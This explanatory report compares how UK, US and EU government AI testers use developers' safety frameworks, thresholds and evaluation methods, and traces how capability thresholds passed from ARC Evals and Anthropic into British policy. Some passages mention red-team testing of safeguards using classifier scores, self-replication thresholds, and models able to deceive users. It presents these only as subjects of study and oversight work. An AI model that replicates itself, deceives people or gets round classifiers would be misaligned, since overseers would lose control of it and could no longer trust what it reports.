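# Government testers' use of AI developers' own risk thresholds and evaluation methods

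## What a government AI test consists of

Government bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network on their own. The companies that build the models test for the same capabilities. Since September 2023 they have been publishing safety frameworks, which state what dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model shows them. The United Kingdom opened the first government testing institute two months after the first framework appeared. From then on, government testers could adopt the companies' lists of dangers, risk thresholds and methods, or develop their own. A company has an interest in making its own test easy to pass, but it also knows its models better than an outsider does, so copying from it may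 be reasonable.

### The four parts of a test

A government AI test consists of a threat model, a capability threshold, an evaluation method and an interpretation of the result. An invented example shows how these parts fit together.

A threat model describes who could cause which harm with an AI model, and by what steps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company frameworks by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, treats threat models as plausible pathways from an AI system to catastrophe. Suppose a criminal gang of ordinary skill wants to lock up a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom. The gang can infect one office computer with a fake invoice, but none of its members can get from there to the server that holds the records. An AI model might help them do that. The ability a tester looks for depends on the attacker. A foreign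 intelligence service already employs people who can cross a network, so a tester worried about spies would look for some other ability, such as finding software flaws that nobody knows about yet.

The capability threshold turns the story into a level of ability that calls for stronger protection or a halt once a model reaches it. For the hospital, the threshold might be that the model can start from one infected office computer and, without human help, reach the records server of a network with ordinary defences. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of harm. The yearly harm that a model adds is very roughly $N \times \Delta p \times H$, where $N$ is the number of attacks that gangs attempt each year, $\Delta p$ is the rise in their chance of success due to the model, and $H$ is the damage from one success. Testing the model helps estimate $\Delta p$ but reveals almost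 nothing about $N$ or $H$. This is one reason to base thresholds on capabilities, and also a reason to ask how much harm a given capability threshold implicitly allows.

The next part is the evaluation method, the procedure that measures the ability. Engineers could build a practice network of a dozen virtual machines, plant the weaknesses that real hospitals leave unrepaired, give the model a command line on one machine and record how far it gets on a fixed budget of time and computing. Other methods cost less or more. In a review of its first year, Britain's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, in February 2025) described automated sets of hundreds of questions, sessions in which experts on a threat probe the model through a scenario, and studies of uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than without it. Uplift studies resemble randomised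 trials in which novices or computer science students attempt a task with AI and researchers measure whether it helped. A question set can show that a model can answer questions about how intruders move between machines. The practice network tests whether the model can do this itself, and an uplift study tests whether it can help a gang member complete the job.

With any test method, a low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. A model can fail a task because nobody gave it a program for scanning the network, or because its developer trained it to refuse requests about hacking. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools and further training. METR found a commitment to elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks. Poor elicitation is hard for an outsider to spot because the score does not show it.

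Suppose the model reaches the records server in 3 of 20 runs. The threshold is worded in terms of what the model "can" do, which fits one success in twenty about as well as nineteen. Somebody therefore has to choose a pass mark, the success rate at which the tester reports that the model has reached the threshold. Two honest testers with different pass marks could report opposite conclusions from the same score. The right pass mark depends on the threat model. If the gang can keep trying, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is about 80% for $p = 0.15$ and ten tries. If the hospital notices the first failure and throws the intruder out, the chance stays at 15%. Twenty runs are also too few to measure the success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38% (a 95% confidence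 interval), and even a model that failed all twenty could have a true rate as high as 14%.

### The companies' frameworks

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds. Three come from the developers that the AI Safety Institute said it had worked with on testing in its first year: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The wording below is from the versions METR compared, though Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its policy.

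| Framework | Its name for a threshold | Threshold for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Capability Threshold | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | High; above it, Critical | The model gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables the novice to create a known threat |
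| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Critical Capability Level | The model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm at a severe scale |

The developers in the table describe much the same harm but measure it differently. OpenAI compares a new model with what was available in 2021, before the current chatbots, so the model cannot look harmless just because last year's model already gave the same help. Google DeepMind includes expected harm in its threshold, which brings it close to a risk threshold. None of the three definitions contains a number, so whoever runs the test has to set the pass mark by deciding what counts as "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe". METR notes that only xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

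Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold must have adequate safeguards before the company deploys it, and one that reaches the Critical threshold must have them during development. A company that applies its own framework therefore decides both whether a model has crossed a threshold and what the company must do as a result.

### The testers and their powers

UK AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department and tests models by agreement with their developers. By its first anniversary, in November 2024, it had evaluated 16 models. It stressed then that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed a model as safe. It also expected the government to put it on a statutory footing, which had not happened two years later. *Guardrails for growth*, a report of 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business,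 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds. The committee wrote that UK AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

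The institute depends on the goodwill of the companies, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts it. That arrangement began to look fragile in the autumn of 2026, for a reason that had little to do with the companies' own wishes. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports from September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list the others. At the end of November, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister was still calling on companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's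 help with independent evaluation.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. Its access agreements predate the latest name. NIST's press release of 29 August 2024, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, describes the earliest agreements, memoranda of understanding under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

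On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which matters a good deal for elicitation because a model that refuses to attack the hospital network scores zero even if it is capable of the attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, all five of the large American developers were then taking part, but they did so voluntarily, and the centre had no permanent basis in law.

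The U.S. center is also small. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and reports that in November the center had no permanent head and was no longer publishing its research. Unpublished evaluations make it hard to trace where a test came from, because readers cannot compare a threshold that only the tester and the developer have seen.

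The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, joined the testers in June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 gave its director a part in setting a classified standard for models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director also makes the final decision on which models meet that standard. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days with such a model before outside partners receive it. Providing this access is also voluntary. Neither the government nor a company has to release the results or say that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

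Among government testers, only the EU AI Office can require a developer to provide access to a model. The Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's AI law. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. The Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act or to investigate serious risks across the EU, and the Commission may demand access for these evaluations. A provider that refuses access or breaches its other duties faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a high score on a dangerous-capability test is not in itself a breach. A provider's duties after a high score depend partly on risk tiers that it defines for itself under the EU Code of Practice.

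### Inheritance and capture

A part of a government test, such as its threat model, threshold or method, is inherited if the government took it from a developer. For each of the four parts, this raises the questions of whether it came from a developer and whether that matters. The answers can differ between parts. For example, a government could use a company's practice network, which took months to build, but set its own pass mark of 10% where the company had chosen 50%. It could also build its own network but judge the result by the company's definition of "significant" help.

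Similar wording does not prove that a government copied a company, because both may have taken it from METR, which introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, before any company had adopted one. Developers also use government tools. UK AISI gave away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and by its first anniversary some of the leading developers were using it. Other methods come from third parties. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, published through a partnership with the American centre.

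The Commons committee wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept must be informed by research and rest with a government accountable to Parliament. On that view, government testers who adopt a developer's risk threshold hand over a public decision, while adopting its evaluation method is a matter of competence. The two are harder to separate in practice. In the hospital example, turning 3 successes out of 20 into a yes or a no required a judgement about how much danger is acceptable.

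The concern is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. This can happen through pressure, when firms lobby, threaten to take their business or cooperation elsewhere, or hold out the prospect of a job, and officials soften what they would otherwise have done. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the American centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that findings might be altered or muted in deference to the industry. They did not identify any altered findings, and others argued that closeness to the President could bring the centre more money and standing.

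Capture can also happen without pressure, when testers depend on the industry for information and ideas. A tester who sees models only when their makers agree, and who learned from those makers what to look for, may come to share their view of what counts as dangerous without noticing that there was a choice. The dependence extends to staff. In April 2026 the American centre appointed as its director Collin Burns, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he was removed within four days. According to Tom's Hardware, The Washington Post reported that White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up equity in the company to take the job. His removal dealt with one possible conflict of interest, but the centre also lost a director who knew from the inside how two of the companies it tests do their own testing.

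## How capability thresholds passed from companies to governments

Tracing an idea from a developer to a government requires matching the wording, ordering the documents by date, finding how the idea could have travelled, ruling out a common source, and checking whether ideas also passed from governments to developers. The capability threshold is a good test case because its early history is mostly public and runs only from May 2023 to May 2024.

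### Tracing an idea

How much a shared phrase counts for depends on how easily two people could have arrived at it separately. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{copying})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{no copying})}$$

This ratio is close to 1 for the word "threshold", since engineers, doctors and tax officials all use the word without having got it from an AI company. The ratio is much higher for an unusual cluster of terms or a shared mistake. Editors of medieval manuscripts work out which scribe copied from which largely by looking for errors that two copies share.

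Dates alone cannot establish copying, though they can rule it out, and drafts often circulate for months before publication. A route is a way the idea could have moved, such as a citation, a letter, shared software or an employee who changed jobs. Citations are the best evidence because the later author acknowledges the source.

It is easy to overlook a common source. If a non-profit advises a company and then a ministry, their documents will resemble each other, and the company's may well come out first, even though the ministry took nothing from it. Details that the company and the ministry share but the non-profit never used are better evidence of direct borrowing. Governments may also have influenced the company first. It may have written its policy because officials asked for one, or borrowed its structure from a government standard, in which case a government that draws on the policy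 is partly reusing its own idea.

### Six documents in twelve months

In May 2023, the research paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers should test their models for abilities such as hacking and weapons design, and base decisions about training and release on the results. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) took effect on 19 September. A week later, METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which described in general terms what such a policy should contain. METR was then called ARC Evals and was the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

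On 27 October 2023, five days before it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a menu of safety practices. In February 2024 the new AI Safety Institute described its own testing in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. At a summit in Seoul that May, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

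| Date | Text | Wording | What follows when a model reaches the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues | "Report when certain dangerous capability thresholds have been passed" | Developers tell one another |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | "a series of AI capability thresholds that represent increasing potential risks" | Stricter security and safeguards, or a pause until they are ready |
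| 26 September 2023 | METR | "what level of AI capabilities an AI developer is prepared to handle safely" | The developer stops deploying or scaling up until its protection improves |
| 27 October 2023 | UK Government | "Pre-specify 'risk thresholds' that limit the level of risk accepted" | Safeguards the company chose in advance, and notice to the government |
| February 2024 | AI Safety Institute | "meaningfully lower barriers for bad actors seeking to cause real world harm" | No threshold; the institute gives the developer feedback |
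| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced (paraphrase) | The company reduces the risk or, in the extreme, does not develop or deploy the model |

Searching only for the word "threshold" would give a misleading history of the idea. The May 2023 paper used the word in a proposal for warning rival developers. Shevlane and colleagues feared that detailed test results would reveal coming products to competitors, so they suggested reporting only that a model had passed some high level. Elsewhere in the paper, without using the word, they wrote that sufficiently concerning results should lead a developer to delay or pause a training run. Anthropic combined the two ideas, so that a defined level of capability triggered a defined obligation. METR described the same arrangement and called the levels "limits".

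### Who wrote the early texts

By date, Anthropic beat METR by a week. The citations reverse that order. Anthropic wrote that its commitments were in the spirit of a framework "being developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals", and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. In announcing the policy, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework, and at the time of the Bletchley summit Anthropic again described responsible scaling policies as a suggestion of the Alignment Research Center. METR makes the same claim for itself. A claim of that kind from METR alone would deserve some suspicion, but here the company is giving credit away. (A company might also like the public to know that its safety policy had an independent author, so the credit is not entirely against its interest.)

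Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and placed its models at the time in ASL-2. A model could reach ASL-3 by showing early signs that it could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic set the threshold for this at a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks, and developed the evaluations in consultation with Christiano and the non-profit ARC Evals.

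Christiano also co-wrote the May 2023 paper. Thirteen of its 21 authors worked for AI companies, ten of them at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The other eight came from universities, policy institutes and the Alignment Research Center, and included Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and Toronto. Shevlane and colleagues nonetheless asked policymakers to mandate external audits of the most capable models, and wrote that in a mature system a risky training run might need a regulator's approval. They also asked developers to write their own internal policies, which happened within four months.

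Anthropic's definition of a catastrophic risk suggests that the company drew on this paper directly. Shevlane and colleagues illustrated an "extreme" risk with tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic used the same dollar figure but put the deaths in the thousands. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who co-wrote the May paper, is an obvious link between the two, although others working on the subject may also have been using round numbers like these.

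Capability thresholds were therefore only partly the work of companies. A company wrote the first binding policy, and most of the research paper's authors worked for companies, but both parties trace the if-then rule to a non-profit, ARC Evals. The non-profit was not wholly independent of the industry. Before September 2023 it had tested GPT-4 and Claude ahead of their wider release, which required permission from OpenAI and Anthropic. As far as the documents show, none of the companies paid for the idea, but ARC Evals needed their cooperation to work on it.

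### How the idea reached the British government

The strongest match between company and government texts concerns a technical problem. A developer cannot test a model continuously while training it, so the model might cross a dangerous level between two tests. Anthropic chose to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power that training would have needed without improvements in technique) and to design the tests to give a warning while reaching the dangerous level would still take six times as much effective compute. If a model just misses the warning level $W$ at one test, it will have reached almost $4W$ by the next. The danger begins at $6W$, so effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 while the evaluators finish their work.

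Anthropic described this as a way to "mitigate" the risk of "overshooting" a threshold by creating a "buffer", with evaluations "intentionally designed" to trigger at lower levels of capability. Five weeks later, the UK Government advised companies to mitigate the risk of "overshooting" thresholds by using "intentionally lower buffer thresholds to trigger actions". Two drafters might independently think of a safety margin, but they would be much less likely to both describe it using "mitigate", "overshooting", "buffer", "intentionally", "lower" and "trigger".

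Companies also had a way to pass their ideas to the government before it published its paper. In September, Michelle Donelan, then the Technology Secretary, had asked leading companies to set out their safety policies. According to Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*, the company replied in a letter dated 5 October, three weeks before the paper came out. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their policies on the same day as the paper. In the accompanying press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the UK Government called responsible capability scaling a new framework that several companies were "already putting into action". It openly described the paper as a consolidation of thinking from companies, academia and civil society.

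METR is the obvious candidate for a common source. At the start of its September 2023 account, METR wrote that it had been consulting "several parties", and a footnote there cites a speech and tweets by Donelan, a press release from a California state senator and a blog post by Anthropic. This suggests that METR was talking to Anthropic and the ministry at about the same time. The British text also uses similar wording to METR's. METR defined its limits by asking which "specific observations" would show that further scaling was unsafe, and the UK Government wanted thresholds based on "specific, testable observations", so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. METR's account does not mention the overshooting or the buffer, however, so British officials most likely worked from both METR and Anthropic. Alternatively, Anthropic and the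 officials could both have drawn on a longer guide from METR, which had sample language for such policies.

The officials also changed Anthropic's approach by defining thresholds as levels of risk rather than capability. One example was a level of risk from cyberattacks or fraud that no model release should create. Companies would then link these risk thresholds to dangerous capabilities. The UK Government suggested that companies publish their thresholds, set them in consultation with outsiders including government authorities, and notify those authorities when a model met one and again before deployment. As a possible test of whether a risk was acceptable, it suggested asking whether the risk was "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle that came from British health and safety law, not from AI companies. The press release, however, described thresholds as Anthropic did, with companies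 deciding at what level of dangerous *capabilities* they would slow down or pause.

### Ideas that came from governments

Some ideas also passed from governments to companies. Anthropic based its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require more secure laboratories for more dangerous pathogens. The if-then structure of Anthropic's policy closely resembles that system. The company acknowledged "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, EU and US alongside its debt to ARC Evals. Leading companies had also committed to six of the nine processes on the British list in July 2023, in an announcement by the White House. Responsible capability scaling was not among those six, so British officials probably took up the idea between July and October.

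One sentence in Anthropic's reply to the British government could mean that the government prompted the company's policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a part of that reply, Anthropic welcomes British advocacy of the idea, says that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies, and then writes, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". If "this" refers to the advocacy, the government asked for the document from which it later borrowed. But "this" seems more likely to refer to the wish that other developers adopt such policies, which is closer in the text, and in that case the government had no part in it. The dates do not settle the matter, since Donelan's request and Anthropic's policy both date from September.

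In an edit made on 26 October 2023, the day before the British paper appeared, METR wrote that its framework of responsible scaling policies was a first step for companies, "rather than designed for policymakers", and no substitute for regulation. METR hoped regulators would learn from the companies' experience without simply copying their policies, and expected outsiders to want higher safety standards than developers had imposed on themselves.

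### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit that the United Kingdom hosted with South Korea, continue the British approach of October 2023. They leave the main decisions to the companies. Each company sets out the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explains how it chose them, and assesses whether its models have breached them. A company should define its thresholds with input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate. The commitments don't oblige the company to accept that advice, or require a government to have its own threshold for comparison.

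The if-then rule had gone from a non-profit to a company and then to a government. At the Seoul summit, governments passed it to companies that had taken no part in writing it. METR counts sixteen original signatories and four later ones. Its comparison of company policies covered three in August 2024 and twelve by December 2025, including those of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Naver, a South Korean one. Such developers received a template that their larger competitors had helped to shape. This raises a different concern from developers writing the state's test, because rules that an incumbent can meet may be harder for a newcomer.

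Three of the twelve companies, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, departed from the template by publishing frameworks without capability thresholds. Companies followed the British emphasis on risk even less closely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists capability thresholds among the common elements of company frameworks but finds that risk thresholds are often only implicit, because many frameworks do not connect a capability to the harm it might cause. Governments had asked the companies how much risk was too much, and many of them answered with a level of capability, as Anthropic had done in 2023.

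### People who changed sides

METR expected people, as well as documents, to carry the practice into government. It described developers' field-tested practices, and the staff who had run them, as "immensely valuable resources" for later rules, and mentioned "people to hire" as one of the benefits. Governments did hire people with this background. Jade Leung, one of two people from OpenAI who co-wrote the May 2023 paper, became chief technology officer of UK AISI, whose chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024.

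Christiano appears most often in this history. He co-wrote the May 2023 paper, METR credits him with much of the intellectual content and design of its framework, and Anthropic names him as a source of its policy. He then went to work for a government tester. The threshold idea came from a fairly small group of people who moved between employers, so it makes little sense to classify it as a company idea or a government idea. Leung had also helped organise a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations in February 2023, before any of the six documents existed.

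Staff moves show that methods could have passed from companies to government, but little more. A researcher who leaves a company may take its methods along, or may leave because of doubts about them. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other OpenAI author of the May 2023 paper, resigned in 2024 and became one of the company's best-known critics. To show that someone brought a particular test into government, one would want evidence that their old employer had a similar test and that it first appeared at the institute after they arrived. The AI Safety Institute reported in February 2024 that it had two dozen researchers with over 165 years of combined experience, an average of about seven years each, but did not say where they had gained it.

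Collin Burns was director of CAISI for only four days in April 2026, so he is unlikely to have brought anything from OpenAI or Anthropic into the centre's tests. His removal over his ties to Anthropic shows that officials were willing to block the movement of staff from a company they distrusted. But the British government had published its version of the threshold two and a half years earlier, and dismissing a director does not change the ideas an institution already uses.

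### From the idea to the tests

The UK AI Safety Institute's first account of its methods sets no capability threshold, so of all the documents it fits least well with the idea that governments simply copied companies. The institute planned to assess "the extent to which" advanced systems lower the barriers for people who want to cause harm, concentrating on chemical and biological capabilities and on cyberattacks. It also wrote that it was not responsible for release decisions. A tester in that position has less need of a threshold, since nothing happens when a model crosses it. Thresholds had entered British policy three months earlier as something for companies to set and act on. On the public record, then, the British state adopted the companies' idea of thresholds but left companies to set them.

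Anthropic's 50% pass mark, fourfold testing interval and sixfold buffer appear in neither British document. Neither these texts nor the later laws that require developers to state thresholds prove that UK AISI uses a company's pass mark today.

There are some hints about where the tests came from. The AI Safety Institute had scoped and prioritised its agenda through "engagement across industry and academia", so companies had a say in what it looked for. Its interest in whether models can create copies of themselves online matches METR's work on autonomous replication, and it showed some of METR's unpublished research at the Bletchley summit. The partners it named for its early demonstrations included METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the security firm Trail of Bits. None of the named partners developed frontier models, which suggests that at least some of the institute's methods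 did not come through AI developers. Tracing a particular test would require its questions, its scoring rules and their dates, but the institute keeps the details of its methodology confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the results.

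## Choosing which dangers to test for

A tester has to choose which dangers to test for before writing thresholds or test questions. UK AISI keeps the details of its tests confidential, but most testers publish the dangers they look for, so it is easier to compare companies' and governments' choices of dangers than their test questions. The choice also matters because nobody measures a danger that isn't on the list.

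### How the lists compare

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the fullest account of how a company chooses which dangers to test for. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and some way to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's list partly reflects outside influence, since the company credits Meta's framework with informing these conditions and takes advice from the US government, among others, when it assesses risks.

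Only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that accelerates AI research met all five conditions. The Anthropic entries in the table come from version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the Google DeepMind entries come from version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Danger | Company frameworks | Government testers and rules | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | UK AISI, CAISI, EU Code | Strong |
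| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | UK AISI, CAISI, Executive Order 14409, EU Code | Strong, though Anthropic has no cyber threshold |
| Loss of human control over AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind; a research topic at OpenAI | UK AISI, EU Code | Partial |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Google DeepMind; a research topic at OpenAI | EU Code | Partial |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Google DeepMind; OpenAI dropped it in 2025 | UK AISI, EU Code | Partial |
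| Automated AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Not among the EU Code's four named risks | Mainly companies |
| Public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole | None | EU Code | Government list only |

Biological and chemical weapons appear on every list except the executive order's. Shein (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* that the order's benchmarking process concerns only "advanced cyber capabilities". That narrow choice fits the rest of the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order directs agencies to harden federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks. CAISI's entries follow the Commerce Department's June 2025 instruction to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

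The EU Code has the longest list of risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers following the Code must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks their model might pose. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the headings for this wider search, including public health, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being.

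Governments are least involved in testing for automated AI research, perhaps because only the companies are in a position to measure it. OpenAI's lower threshold is a model that helps its researchers as much as giving each of them a capable research engineer as an assistant, measured against how they worked in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is met by either a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly caused. An outside tester would need the company's records to check either company's threshold.

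A gap in the table means that the company has published no level of ability at which it would have to strengthen its protections against that danger, so a government would find no threshold to copy. The company may still address the danger in other ways, as Anthropic does by restricting its policy to catastrophic risks and dealing with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

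### A biological threat model with two different actors

"Biological weapons" is too broad a category to test. OpenAI and Anthropic both divide it into two threat models, one for novices and one for experts.

Anthropic considers a novice with only a basic technical background who wants to make and use a known kind of weapon but lacks practical skill at many points. OpenAI divides the process into five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and tests whether a model supplies critical information at each stage, including help when laboratory work goes wrong. OpenAI fears that familiar types of attack would become more likely and more frequent.

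In Anthropic's expert case, a team has millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates of leading universities. It can do most of the work itself, but would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design the new weapon it wants. The model would take that specialist's place, and the harm could equal or exceed that of COVID-19.

Some arithmetic shows why the actor matters so much. If an attack has five stages and the attacker gets through stage $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the chance of completing all five is

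$$P = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5$$

A model that helps with only one stage of an attack can barely help a novice but greatly help an expert team. For example, a hypothetical novice with a 30% chance of success at each of five stages has about a 0.2% chance of completing the attack. A model that raises the chance at one stage to 50% increases the overall chance to only 0.4%, while a model that raises all five stages to 90% increases it to 59%. A hypothetical expert team with a 90% chance at four stages and a 1% chance at the design stage has about a 0.7% chance of completing the attack. A model that raises only the design stage to 50% increases the team's overall chance fiftyfold, to 33%.

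A test for the danger from novices therefore has to cover the whole process, because excellent advice on four stages is little use to someone stuck on the fifth. It also has to show whether people with little training can act on the advice. A test for the danger from experts can concentrate on the bottleneck, but it has to compare the model with some of the best specialists in the world, on problems that may have no known answer. A high score on textbook questions would be some evidence that a model makes novices more dangerous, but almost no evidence that it does the same for an expert team.

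The two companies also use different baselines. Anthropic compares what the expert team can do to what it could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while OpenAI's baseline for novices is set in 2021. A government that used one company's test with the other's baseline would be measuring something neither company had defined.

Most public documents also start with the novice. Google DeepMind's threshold and the AI Safety Institute's early question about lowering barriers both mainly concern attackers with limited resources or skill. One reason to start with novices is that there are far more of them, which means a high $N$ in the formula for yearly harm, $N \times \Delta p \times H$. They also have more to learn. But a defence ministry worried about hostile states might well start with expert teams, which are rarer and could do much greater damage (a high $H$).

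A threat model can also become outdated after a government adopts it. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, three months after introducing the third version of its policy, to follow "the threat model of concern" more closely. A tester who had copied the February wording would have had to notice the change and decide whether to adopt it.

### Where governments depart from the companies' list

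OpenAI tracked persuasion as a danger until April 2025, when it removed the category from its framework. It reasoned that AI persuasion needs society-wide solutions and does not meet its definition of severe harm, although it still prohibits the use of its products for political manipulation and investigates influence operations. The UK's AI Security Institute has kept working on the subject. It lists "Human Influence" as a separate area, and in June 2026 it published a benchmark on AI identity, which draws on how real users probe the topic in conversation and covers five languages in both text and speech.

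Shevlane and colleagues listed persuasion and manipulation among dangerous capabilities in 2023. The EU Code named harmful manipulation as one of its four risks in July 2025, and Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for it that September. That order is consistent with government influence on the company, although the idea predates the Code. British and European officials still include the risk, while OpenAI has dropped it from its list. The officials may have kept an item that company researchers proposed, rather than chosen it independently.

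According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the Code also requires providers to consider a model's propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do) when they identify risks. This matters a good deal for loss of control, since a model might be able to deceive its users but almost never do so.

Companies have responded to growing legal requirements partly by writing additional documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and a Californian law on frontier AI, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. Anthropic plans to use separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy. A company can therefore address the additional dangers on a government's list without adding them to its own.

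UK AISI and CAISI also test safeguards, which may block a plain request for dangerous help but fail when someone phrases it cleverly. Companies test their own safeguards too, using internal teams and rewards for outsiders who find flaws, so governments are testing the same thing more independently.

It is less clear how independently the government testers chose what to test. In its account of working with the two institutes, Anthropic reports that it gave testers direct access to the scores of its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous conversations, so that they could refine their attacks. It stayed in daily contact with them at critical phases. Anthropic also found that being open about its systems let the testers concentrate on valuable areas. This probably helps testers find more flaws per week of work, but it also means that Anthropic helped decide where the government looked,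 and a weakness the company had not thought of might lie outside those areas.

Separate chemistry testing is a smaller departure from developers' methods. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in a single category and uses its biological tests as the indicator for both, reasoning that biological threats could be more severe. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but only average at biology might therefore reach a dangerous level unnoticed. Scale AI's DualChem test covers this gap, which the American centre would have had if it had copied OpenAI's method.

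### Nuclear expertise from the state

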